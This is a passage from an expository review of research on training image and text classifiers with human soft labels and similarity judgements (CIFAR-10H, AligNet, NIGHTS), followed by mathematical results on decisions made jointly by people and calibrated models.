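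They then trained three network designs on about 7,000 photographs, changing the labels of only 900. The tests used 3,000 other photographs with CIFAR-10H votes.

| Labels for the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy with votes | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single correct label | 2.03 | 0.28 |
| Equal probability for every category | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| About 51 votes | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| About 6 individual soft labels | 1.37 | 0.20 |

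Six individual soft labels did about as well as 51 votes. But labels that gave every category the same probability, and so carried no information about the picture, improved calibration just as much. Better calibration is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned where people are unsure. Cross-entropy is better evidence, because the human labels did clearly better on it than the uninformative ones.

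The evidence that people need to give probabilities is weaker. Collins and colleagues used the same answers to build simpler labels, which split the probability equally between each person's top two choices. When the network trained on one person's label at a time, the simpler labels gave a cross-entropy of 1.30, compared with 1.28 for labels that used everything people had said. Collins and colleagues conclude that the probabilities help, but the difference is well within the margins of error.

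Individual soft labels were most useful when each picture had only one annotator, because a single vote gives only a hard label. This could help in fields such as medicine, where experts are scarce. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) describes a similar method that uses confidence ratings from small groups of annotators. It tests the classifiers on items with high agreement. The right answers to these are fairly certain, which makes them a fair test of accuracy but a poor test of whether a model has learned to recognise disputed cases.

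### Separating soft labels from corrected labels

Collecting several new votes can correct a wrong label as well as record doubt. Suppose a dataset labels a handwritten digit "1", but five of six new annotators say "7". A network trained on the new soft label may do better than one trained on the old label, but so might a network trained on the hard label "7".

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio separate the two benefits by adding a third set of labels, the new majority labels. They relabelled about 3,050 digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and about 2,480 synthetic ones. A neural network had made each synthetic digit by blending two digits, and a classifier had supplied its soft label. The 480 annotators saw about 70 images each and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit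 from 0 to 9, which gave about six answers per image. (An appendix gives the number of annotators as 160, but the total number of answers fits 480.)

The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the MNIST digits and 33% of the synthetic ones. The team chose many hard digits, so the share for MNIST as a whole is probably lower. Annotators agreed completely on 60% of the MNIST digits and 19% of the synthetic ones.

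Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on each set of labels, six times each, and scored them against the new majority labels. The table shows the range of accuracy gains across the three networks, in percentage points.

| Test digits | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, people unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, people divided | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
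| Synthetic, people unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, people divided | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

On MNIST, where few of the original labels were wrong, correcting them made little difference and most of the gain came from the soft labels. On synthetic digits that people agreed about, correction gave the larger gain. Comparing only the original and soft labels would have put the benefit of soft labels on those digits at 16 to 20 points, when they added just 4 to 7.

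The two effects are harder to separate for the synthetic digits, because their original labels were already soft. Replacing these with new majority labels corrected some mistakes but also removed all the uncertainty from the labels, so the first column combines two changes. The MNIST test set was also small, with 457 digits, fewer than 200 of them disputed, so a gain of 2.9 points on the disputed digits is only five or six digits.

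Correcting the test labels can also raise measured accuracy without any change to the network. On the disputed MNIST digits, the convolutional network LeNet was 72.5% accurate when trained and tested with the original labels, and 76.6% accurate when trained with soft labels and tested with corrected ones. Correcting the test labels accounted for 1.4 of the 4.1 points gained.

The soft labels had a larger effect on how closely the outputs matched people's answers. On the disputed MNIST digits, LeNet's average divergence from the human soft labels was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. Correcting the labels accounts for about 36% of the total reduction, and the soft labels for the rest. A divergence of 2.21 means that the network typically gave people's answers about 11% of the probability they should have had (e^−2.21). At 0.67 this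 rises to 51%, which is still far from a match. On digits that people agreed about, the divergence stayed at about 0.18 whichever labels the network was trained on.

Networks trained on soft labels were also less sure of the digits that annotators were unsure about. For LeNet on MNIST, the Spearman correlation between the network's confidence and the share of annotators who chose "unsure" at least once was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels. These correlations are from the last stages of training and seem to have been measured on the training digits. The majority-label network's average confidence on disputed digits was 0.96, although it got only 74% of such digits right in the test. A network that has learned its soft labels well will be unsure about the disputed digits it was trained on, so the correlations don't show that it would recognise new digits that people would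 be unsure about.

### Soft labels made by a model

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use another model's probabilities as soft labels. Results on the synthetic digits show how this can go wrong. When Pavlovic and colleagues scored LeNet against the model-made labels, its accuracy on the disputed digits was 88% after training on those labels and 59% after training on human soft labels. When they scored the same networks against the human majority, the order reversed, with 56% for the model-made labels and 65% for the human ones. Divergence from the human soft labels was also higher after training on model-made labels (1.61) than after training on human ones (0.48).

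The network trained on model-made labels had almost no tendency to be less confident about the digits that people were unsure about. With two hidden layers, the correlation between its confidence and the share of unsure annotators was −0.10, compared with −0.72 after training on human soft labels. The model-made labels also contained uncertainty, but about different digits.

These results concern one method of making digits and labels, and other methods may do better. In Peterson and colleagues' experiments, averaging the outputs of all eight networks before any training on human labels gave a cross-entropy of 0.41 with the human votes, closer than any single network trained only on correct labels. DenseNet reached 0.32 after training on votes, but by then it had also been trained on 9,000 more photographs. Model-made soft labels can therefore capture part of human disagreement, but developers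 need at least some human votes to measure how much.

### Label smoothing as a free alternative

Label smoothing is another cheap option. It takes a fixed share α of the probability away from the hard label and spreads it equally over all the labels. With two labels and α = 0.3, every picture labelled "cat" gets the target 85% cat and 15% dog. If this worked as well as human votes, there would be no reason to pay for the votes.

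Kohli tested five strengths of smoothing on the ChaosNLI texts. The divergence from the vote distribution was 0.226 with ordinary majority labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing and 0.136 with human soft labels. The best smoothing thus achieved about 57% of the improvement seen with soft labels, without extra annotation. But smoothing did not help the models identify disputed texts. Their entropy correlation was between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, compared with 0.49 with majority labels and 0.64 with human soft labels.

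This is because smoothing adds the same amount of doubt to every text. On the most disputed third of the texts, the strongest smoothing gave a lower divergence than the human soft labels (0.143 compared with 0.167), but on the clearest third its divergence was more than twice theirs (0.265 compared with 0.121). An operator needs human votes to know which texts people would dispute, but may not need them just to make probabilities less extreme.

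Kohli also tested whether the models had merely learned the opinions of particular annotators. Soft labels kept their advantage when Kohli trained the models on 80 annotators' answers for each text and tested them against those of the other 20.

### Results on other datasets

Singh and colleagues compared soft and hard labels on ChaosNLI, on 3,700 texts rated for politeness, and on 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to include many that people disagreed about. For each kind of label, they trained a small network ten times on the output of a large pretrained model, which they kept fixed.

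| | ChaosNLI | Politeness | Disputed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hard labels | 51.8% | 52.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, soft labels | 55.3% | 52.0% | 78.1% |
| Divergence from votes, hard labels | 0.367 | 0.430 | 0.596 |
| Divergence from votes, soft labels | 0.319 | 0.361 | 0.406 |
| Increase in entropy correlation | 119% | 24% | 40% |

Soft labels reduced the divergence on all three datasets but improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI. The reductions in divergence were 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of 20%. Singh and colleagues give the average as 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone.

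The 119% increase on ChaosNLI took the entropy correlation from only 0.13 to 0.28. Kohli's models reached 0.49 with majority labels alone. Kohli retrained a whole language model that had already learned this kind of task, whereas Singh and colleagues trained only the small network on top. On these texts, the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the choice of labels.

Mendes and colleagues also trained networks on soft labels in their study of human and model uncertainty in photographs. The correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty rose from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H, from 0.003 to 0.09 on CIFAR-10N and from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. The highest of these correlations accounts for only 22% of the variation in human disagreement. The rise on ImageNet-16H may also have another explanation. The network trained on hard labels had seen only clear photographs, whereas a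 network trained on human votes would have seen distorted ones, because votes exist only for those. Training on distorted photographs could improve a network's uncertainty estimates even without the human votes.

Mendes and colleagues claim in their abstract that soft labels can improve calibration without reducing accuracy. Their experiment does not support this claim, because for soft labels they report only the three correlations and no figures for calibration or accuracy.

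Soft labels do not always bring a model closer to the votes. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained classifiers to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people. They measured the distance from the votes by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1. Three standard methods did slightly worse with soft labels (0.528 to 0.538) than with majority labels (0.516 to 0.524). Their own method, which averages many versions of the classifier's final layer, scored about 0.49 with either kind of label.

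The measure may partly explain this result. Like the distribution error, Jensen–Shannon divergence rewards overconfidence when items have few votes. If 70% of people would choose one of two labels and the dataset records a single vote, a model gets the best expected score by giving that label a probability of about 82%. The bias should be smaller with three to five votes, but it could still favour the more confident models trained on majority labels, so cross-entropy would have been a fairer test.

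Confirming small gains in accuracy also requires many training runs. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) describes classifiers trained on an expert's soft labels for old manuscripts. The researchers found that a single run cannot establish a difference in accuracy of less than about 5 percentage points, and most of the gains from soft labels are smaller than that. Soft labels did bring the classifiers closer to the expert's judgement of regional style, reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.290 to 0.193, but the improvement was statistically significant in only one of two repeats of the training.

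### Closeness to the votes and better decisions

Many of these experiments judge a network by its divergence from human votes, which is what soft-label training minimises. A lower divergence on new items shows that the network has learned something general about people's votes, but not that it is more trustworthy, unless the votes are the right target for the task. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes between matching human judgements and making good decisions. It cites a large 2025 study in which two simple methods, soft labels and training on each annotator's answer separately, did better than more complex ones. However, that study scored the methods by their overlap with human judgements.

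A more direct test would use a task with known outcomes and have each network refer to a person the 20% of cases it is least certain about. If the network trained on votes made fewer errors on the remaining cases, its uncertainty would be more useful. Peterson and colleagues found that such networks are less confident mainly when they are wrong, which suggests that they could pass this test. But those networks were trained on few images, and the result doesn't show whether label smoothing would do as well.

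People's doubt also causes difficulties after training, when a system relies on their answers. The University of Cambridge's *How sure is sure?* describes systems that classify birds, handwritten digits and chest X-rays with help from a person, who might say, for example, whether a bird is red or orange. Training with uncertain labels made these systems better at handling uncertain answers, but their performance fell rapidly when people rather than machines supplied the answers. The team used real people's doubt for the birds but simulated it for the digits and X-rays.

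### Cost and choice of annotators

Asking fewer annotators for more detailed answers doesn't necessarily cost less, because each answer takes longer. The table compares three image datasets, using the pay rates and working times their creators report.

| Dataset | Answers per image | Seconds per answer | Seconds per image | Pay per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 51 | 4.5 | 230 | $0.39 |
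| Collins and colleagues | 6 | 32 | 192 | $0.43 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | 6 | 12.5 | 76 | £0.33 |

Pay per image was similar partly because hourly pay differed, from about $6 for Peterson and colleagues' workers to £15.65 for Pavlovic and colleagues'. The times aren't fully comparable either, because the 4.5 seconds include instructions and practice. Collins and colleagues estimate that workers spent only 1.8 seconds on each picture itself. At that rate, 51 votes would take 92 seconds, about half as long as six detailed answers.

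At $0.39 per image, votes for all 50,000 standard CIFAR-10 training images would cost about $19,000. Peterson and colleagues suggest a way to save money, since about 30% of their images accounted for most of the disagreement. A team could collect a few votes for every image, then pay for more only where people disagree or a model is unsure. The team would still miss some disputed images, because a few voters often agree by chance.

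Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that 50 answers per image are not strictly necessary, because an average of six was enough for a large improvement. They did not test whether more answers would have helped more. Their annotators judged all ten digits separately, so six of these answers contain more information than six ordinary votes. With ordinary votes, a team might still need the 20 to 50 annotators per item that Kohli's entropy correlation required.

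Soft labels also depend on who the annotators are and what they are told to do. Peterson and colleagues asked workers to answer as quickly and accurately as possible, which may have added careless mistakes to the votes. If people misclick on 2% of clear pictures, a network that learns the votes perfectly will assign only 98% probability to the correct labels for those pictures. Collins and colleagues recruited only people in the United States who spoke English as a first language. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited in France, Germany and the United States, in case people from different countries read a handwritten 1 or 7 differently, but found no notable differences.

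Annotators' background is likely to matter more for judgements such as politeness, where earlier research cited by Singh and colleagues found that demographics influenced ratings. Background also matters for expert tasks. A network trained on online workers' votes about chest X-rays would learn which images confuse people without medical training, and a radiologist might find many of those images easy.

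## Training experiments that use human judgements of similarity

Soft labels from votes show which categories people confuse in a particular picture. They rarely show that people think a dog is more like a fish than like a bicycle, because few photographs leave people torn between all three. Researchers collect such judgements of similarity with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least. Given a cat, a dog and a car, nearly everyone would pick the car. Given a cat, a dog and a tiger, some people would pick the dog because the others are felines, and some the tiger because it isn't a pet. The spread of picks shows how uncertain the judgement is, and its entropy is highest, at log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, when the picks divide equally.

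People disagree about the tiger for a different reason than they disagree about the blurred animal. Everyone can see that the tiger is a tiger, but people differ on what makes things alike, and no answer is wrong. A model could therefore learn to copy this kind of disagreement without learning when a picture is hard to recognise.

### How AligNet passes on human judgements

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes AligNet, a method for teaching existing vision models how people judge similarity. The method starts with THINGS, a public dataset in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among photographs of 1,854 objects. These objects can form about 1.06 billion sets of three, so people have judged fewer than 1 in 200 of those sets.

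The choices are too sparse to measure human uncertainty by counting how often people disagreed about the same three pictures, so the researchers estimated it with a statistical model called VICE. The model places each object on several dimensions and estimates how uncertain each position is. The researchers drew 50 random versions of the positions, calculated the probability of each choice in every version, and averaged the results.

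The researchers then fitted a teacher model to these estimates. They chose SigLIP-So400m, which had learned from images and their captions and represents each picture as 1,152 numbers. The similarity of two pictures is the product of their numbers, added up, and softmax converts the three similarities in a set into probabilities. If the similarity is 2 for the cat and dog and 0 for the other two pairs, the probability that the car is the odd one out is

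e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.79

The team left SigLIP unchanged and trained a linear adjustment of its 1,152 numbers so that its probabilities came closer to the human estimates. They penalised large distortions to keep pictures that were already close together near each other. The teacher's agreement with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the researchers put the limit set by people's own inconsistency at 66.7%. The adjustment therefore raised agreement from about a third of the way between guessing and that limit to 85% of the way.

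Next, they used the teacher to sort about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet into 500 clusters. They drew 10 million sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave each set a soft label. They then trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce the probabilities in these labels while staying close to their original settings.

### Agreement with people

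To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new dataset called Levels from 473 people, with five people judging each set of three. In an earlier version of the paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) also trained the same students with the original SigLIP teacher, before its adjustment to human choices, as a control. The table shows how often two students matched the majority of the five people. ViT-B is an ordinary image classifier, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

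| Images in the set | Student | Before training | Original teacher | Human-adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| Three categories | DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| One category | ViT-B | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| One category | DINOv2 | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| Two from one category, one from another | ViT-B | 88.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| Two from one category, one from another | DINOv2 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

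The human data mattered most for images from three categories, but 20 of ViT-B's 32 points of improvement on those images came from the original teacher. DINOv2 got worse with the original teacher and improved only with the adjusted one. For images from a single category, the human data added 3 points for ViT-B. THINGS has one picture per object, so it contains no direct comparisons between, for example, three pictures of the same kind of dog.

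On sets from three categories, the students matched the majority more often than one person matched the majority of the other four (61.9%). This doesn't mean the students judge similarity better than people, because a model that gives the most popular answer will beat most individuals, whose answers vary. Suppose 60% of people would pick the car and 20% would pick each of the other two images. A model that always picks the car would match the majority of five people about 77% of the time, if ties are broken at random, while one person would match the majority of four others only about 49% of the time.

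The team also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, without similarity training. It scored 61.3% on sets from three categories, well below the AligNet students. It also scored 61.3% on sets from one category, higher than five of the seven students. The researchers say, however, that neither of the two Gemini models they tested matched AligNet's performance. Newer models may have come closer.

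### The uncertainty match

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a student model's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for each set, and compared it with how long people took to answer. For sets from three categories, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 before AligNet training and from 0.48 to 0.51 afterwards. In the supplement, they describe the correlations after training as close to 0.4, but either figure is a large improvement. Training with the original teacher improved the correlations less, and for DINOv2 it weakened the correlation.

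Response time is an indirect measure of doubt. For sets from three categories, its correlation with disagreement among the five people was only 0.33, so the student models' uncertainty predicted response times better than people's own disagreement did. This does not necessarily mean that the models capture doubt better than a larger group of people would, because five votes give only a rough estimate of disagreement, while a model's entropy has no such sampling error.

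The researchers also compared their linear adjustment, which uses the estimated human uncertainty, with an older one fitted to single choices. The new adjustment predicted disagreement and response times as well as the older one or better. This is some evidence for using soft labels, but the comparison did not include fully trained student models, so it doesn't show how much of AligNet's improvement comes from the soft labels and how much from the general structure of human similarity judgements.

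### Learning from few examples and robustness

The students also became better at ordinary classification. In one test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's output, using a single labelled example per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. All the models improved on the BREEDS tests, in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

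The supplement gives average gains of 5.6 points on ImageNet-A but only 1.8 on pictures with added blur, noise or other damage, and 1.4 on drawings and other artistic versions of objects. The SigLIP students got slightly worse on the last two. Damaged pictures are most like the blurred animal, so AligNet seems to help only a little where people's doubt comes from the image itself. For the newer SigLIP 2, the effect on these ImageNet tests was negligible or harmful.

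Much of the benefit doesn't depend on human judgements. With one labelled example per category, the human-adjusted teacher gave better results than the original teacher in 80 of 110 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the researchers acknowledge that the gains are "in large part due to the teacher model" and their training method. Students also did substantially worse when trained on random sets of images than on sets drawn from clusters.

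Training students directly on the THINGS choices usually reduced their accuracy on ImageNet, because they fitted the 1,854 pictures too closely and learned too little that applied to others. A few million human choices were enough to adjust a strong teacher, but they were much less useful for training students than the 10 million sets the teacher labelled.

### Gains on some tasks and losses on others

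The kind of similarity people judge also affects which tasks improve. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used NIGHTS, a dataset of computer-generated images. People saw a reference image and two variations, which differed in features such as pose, colour, layout and the number of objects, and chose the variation more like the reference. NIGHTS includes only sets of images on which all six to ten raters agreed, so a model can learn about similarity from it but not about human disagreement.

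Sundaram and colleagues trained several vision models on 13,900 of these sets and compared them with the originals.

| Task | Comparisons in which the trained model did better |
|---|---|
| Finding the same item of clothing | 18 of 18 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Outlining objects | 16 of 20 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 |

Some gains were large. An ensemble of three models returned a correct first result in 23.4% of clothing searches, up from 13.5%. Where classification accuracy fell, the drop was smaller, with a median of 2.5 percentage points. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on visual similarity gives similar-looking pictures closer representations in the model, even when they belong to different categories, such as two similar species of bird.

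The gains also depended on the model. Across outlining and depth estimation, the older DINO improved in 27 of 28 comparisons, but DINOv2 improved in only 16 of 28. DINOv2's original training had already included some of the test datasets, which may have left less room for improvement. More training on NIGHTS didn't always help. Performance at finding clothing peaked early and then declined, though it stayed above the original level.

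Replacing NIGHTS with the same number of sets from THINGS made models worse at counting and clothing search. Models trained on THINGS mostly learn broad categories, for example that a dog and a fish are both animals, which helps little with counting dogs. So the term "human-aligned" is too vague to predict whether a model will improve. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses this by specifying which aspect of the images a model should compare. Its fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent vision-language model, was better than the original at finding images that match a requested object or attribute.

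Better classification doesn't by itself bring a model closer to human perception. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models and longer training, which usually improve accuracy, consistently reduced agreement with people's judgements of distorted images.

### Colour associations in 162 models

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) examined whether vision-language models share people's associations between words and colours. The researchers collected colour choices from 325 people for 100 words, using a board of 480 colours. They excluded nine people who reported colour blindness. They then had 162 CLIP-type models, which match images with text, rank the same colours for each word. They did not train any models on the human choices.

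For familiar objects, the models' first choices were often close to people's. Among the SigLIP models, only 3% of first choices for plants fell outside the normal human range, compared with 13% of individual people's choices. But when Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared each model's top five colours with the human answers, the models typically failed 40–70% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models' "confidence cloud" misses the secondary colours people associate with a word.

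Their test does not support that conclusion, and its failure rates are weak evidence about the models' uncertainty. The test compares the centre of the five colours with the centre of the human answers, not how widely each set spreads. It also treats the five colours as independent answers, though a model's top five may be neighbouring shades. If human choices follow a bell-shaped distribution and 30 people answer for each word, even a typical person who named five nearly identical shades would fail about half the time.

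For both "apple" and "toad", the models most often chose the same cell near the middle of the board, which the researchers classify as blue. People usually chose red for the apple and green for the toad. Some models also chose that blue cell repeatedly for numbers and meaningless strings of letters. A definite answer can therefore come from a default rather than a learned association, and a user who sees only the top choice can't tell which.

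### What the experiments say about trust

Google DeepMind (2025) describes AligNet as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how well models matched people's judgements and response times, and how accurate they were on unfamiliar images. Higher accuracy on unfamiliar images is a good reason to trust a model more, whether or not it comes from the human data. The broader claim about trustworthiness is an inference. The researchers mention overconfidence as a weakness of current AI, but they don't report whether AligNet improves calibration or helps a model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

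The uncertainty they measured also differs from the uncertainty a system would use to decide which pictures to refer to a person. A student model's uncertainty about the cat, dog and tiger may match people's, while a classifier built on it still gives the blurred animal a 98% probability of being a cat. Label votes bear directly on that probability. Similarity judgements add information about how categories relate. This may help a model recognise an unfamiliar breed, but the effect on its confidence needs a separate test.

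The evidence that AligNet makes models more interpretable is also indirect, such as plots in which animals, food and furniture form clearer groups after training. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) measured interpretability by asking people to predict where a feature of a model would respond in a new image. Features of models trained on labelled categories were consistently easier to predict than those of self-supervised models, which learn without labels. Yet before AligNet training, the self-supervised DINOv2 agreed with people far more often than the label-trained ViT-B did on sets from three categories in the Levels test. A model can therefore be closer to people in its similarity judgements without being easier for them to understand.

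## Mathematical results on decisions made jointly by a person and a model

Many AI systems only advise a person, who makes the decision. A radiologist, for example, might form an opinion of a scan, look at a model's probability that a growth is malignant, and then decide whether to order a biopsy. Several mathematical results concern the properties that the model's probability needs for the pair to decide well. In most of them, the person's confidence and the model's confidence refer to the same outcome, here malignancy, so a confidence of 10% means that the growth is probably benign.

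### How calibrated advice can mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a sensible person never becomes less willing to act when their own confidence or the model's rises and nothing else changes. For example, a radiologist who orders a biopsy when both confidences are 70% would also order one if both were 80%. They call such decision rules monotone and prove that these rules can fall short of the best decisions even when the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is sound on average.

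Four equally common kinds of scan are enough to show this.

| Model's probability | Radiologist's confidence | Actually malignant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | low | 0% |
| 40% | high | 80% |
| 60% | low | 80% |
| 60% | high | 40% |

The model is calibrated, because 40% of the growths it rates 40% likely to be malignant are malignant, as are 60% of those it rates 60% likely. The radiologist's confidence is sound too, because 40% of growths are malignant when it is low and 60% when it is high. The best possible rule calls the two middle kinds malignant and the others benign, and is right (100 + 80 + 80 + 60)/4 = 80% of the time. But it requires the radiologist to call a growth benign because both confidences are high. The best monotone rule calls everything malignant except the first kind, and is right (100 + 80 + 80 + 40)/4 = 75% of the time.

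This could happen if a harmless type of scar looks suspicious to both the radiologist and the model. A growth that only one of them finds suspicious would usually be malignant, while one that both find suspicious would often be a scar.

The monotone rule still does much better than the radiologist or the model alone, each of which would be right 60% of the time. The theorem concerns only the shortfall from the best possible result, so advice can still be useful. A radiologist who had the table could follow the best rule, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that people are unlikely to discover such a strange rule for themselves.

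The stakes also affect whether anything is lost. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of malignancy is above 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. The best rule is then to order a biopsy for the last three kinds of scan. This rule is monotone, so the same radiologist and model lose nothing.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this problem can arise even if the model gives the exact probability of malignancy based on all its input, because the radiologist may be reacting to something missing from that input, such as the patient's appearance.

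### Human-alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. Let P(h, b) be the true probability of malignancy when the person's confidence is h and the model's is b. The model is perfectly aligned with the person if

P(h, b) ≤ P(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The maximum alignment error is the largest amount by which any such pair breaks this rule. In the example it is 0.4, because at a model probability of 60%, the malignancy rate is 80% when the radiologist's confidence is low but only 40% when it is high.

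With perfect alignment, some monotone rule is as good as any rule can be. With an alignment error of α, the best monotone rule loses at most

α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

where u(t, y) is the value of decision t when the outcome is y, and 1 stands for "biopsy" or "malignant". (The formal definition of α is slightly more lenient than the maximum alignment error, since it allows a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of human confidence to be left out.) If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the bound is 2.5α. For the four kinds of scan this gives 1.0, when the actual loss is 0.05 and no rule could possibly lose more than 1. The bound is correct but very loose, and α would have to be as low as 0.02 to guarantee a loss of no more than five percentage points.

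A model can be human-aligned without being unsure where people are. Suppose a radiologist says 50% for every scan, while a calibrated model always gives 5% or 95%. The two are perfectly aligned, although their uncertainty never matches. Equal uncertainty also does not guarantee alignment. In the four-scan example, if "low" and "high" stand for 40% and 60%, the radiologist and the model are equally unsure about every scan, since both figures have an entropy of 0.97 bits, but the alignment error is still 0.4.

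Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the effect in existing records of 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities or guessed whether someone had a high income. Participants gave their confidence before and after seeing a model's confidence. The researchers scored confidence by how often it was higher for a randomly chosen positive case than for a randomly chosen negative one. After seeing the model's confidence, people outscored the model only on cities, the task with the best alignment.

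The other tasks fit the theory less well. On the income task, where the maximum alignment error was 0.298, people advised by the model almost equalled it (79.9% compared with 80.0%). On the painting task the error was only 0.058, but advised people were well behind the model (82.0% compared with 86.7%), perhaps because they had started out much weaker than it. Each task also had only about 32 different items, which the researchers divided among up to 24 combinations of human and model confidence, so one unusual painting could create an apparent violation. They acknowledge that they can't tell from this comparison whether better alignment would improve decisions on any given task.

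### Multicalibration as a repair

A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of several groups as well as overall. To produce human-alignment, the groups should be the levels of the person's confidence. One method is to ask for the person's confidence first, group past cases by it, and divide each group into bins by the model's probability. The next step is to replace the model's output for each bin with the share of cases in that bin that turned out malignant.

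In the example, the repaired model would give 0%, 80%, 80% and 40% for the four kinds of scan. Calling a growth malignant whenever this figure is above 50% is a monotone rule that is right 80% of the time.

To see why this works in general, suppose that at every level of human confidence, the repaired figure is within α/2 of the true probability. If the figure rises from b to b′, the true probability was at most b + α/2 before and is at least b′ − α/2 afterwards, so it cannot have fallen by more than α. This argument doesn't require the person's confidence to be reliable, so the repair would work even for someone who tends to be more confident when wrong.

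The repair requires many past cases with known outcomes. With three levels of human confidence and eight bins for each, 100 cases per bin would mean 2,400 cases, and a measured rate of 50% would still have a standard error of five percentage points. People also use confidence scales differently, so a repair based on one radiologist's cases may not suit another.

### Learning from outcomes

Such records are still needed when a simple rule is chosen in advance. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn a person's and a model's calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. They prove that unless a rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two.

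For example, suppose a hospital always follows whichever of the radiologist and the model is surer, meaning further from 50%.

| Scans | Radiologist | Model | Outcome | Hospital's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 80% | 100% | malignant | right |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | benign | right |
| 7 | 80% | 30% | benign | wrong |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | malignant | wrong |

Both are calibrated. For instance, 28 of the 35 growths that the radiologist puts at 80% are malignant, as are 3 of the 10 that the model puts at 30%. The radiologist alone would judge 31 of the 40 scans correctly and the model alone 37, but the hospital judges only 30 correctly. The case is also as badly misaligned as possible. Among the growths that the model puts at 30%, all those that the radiologist puts at 60% are malignant, and none of those that the radiologist puts at 80% are. Peng and colleagues identify one arrangement that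 does have a guarantee, in which one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

Alignment makes it easier for people to learn from outcomes when to trust a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures the difficulty by regret, the total value a learner loses compared with using the best rule from the start. With 4 levels of human confidence and 10 of model confidence, a learner has to find the right decision for each of 40 combinations, and there are about a trillion possible rules. Under perfect alignment, the best rule is a cut-off on the model's confidence for each level of human confidence, so the learner has only 4 cut-offs to find and there are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible rules.

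In the worst case, any learner's regret over T decisions grows at least in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and model confidence levels. Under perfect alignment, one algorithm keeps regret within a constant multiple of √(|H| × T log T), which does not depend on |B|.

The researchers tested this on records from the four earlier tasks and from a card game with 703 players. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately, except on incomes, where the true probability didn't rise steadily with the model's confidence. The learners were computer programs, so the results show how much easier the problem becomes, but not how quickly people would solve it. The analysis also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision, whereas a hospital may never find out what a growth was if it doesn't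 biopsy it.

### The value of an independent second opinion

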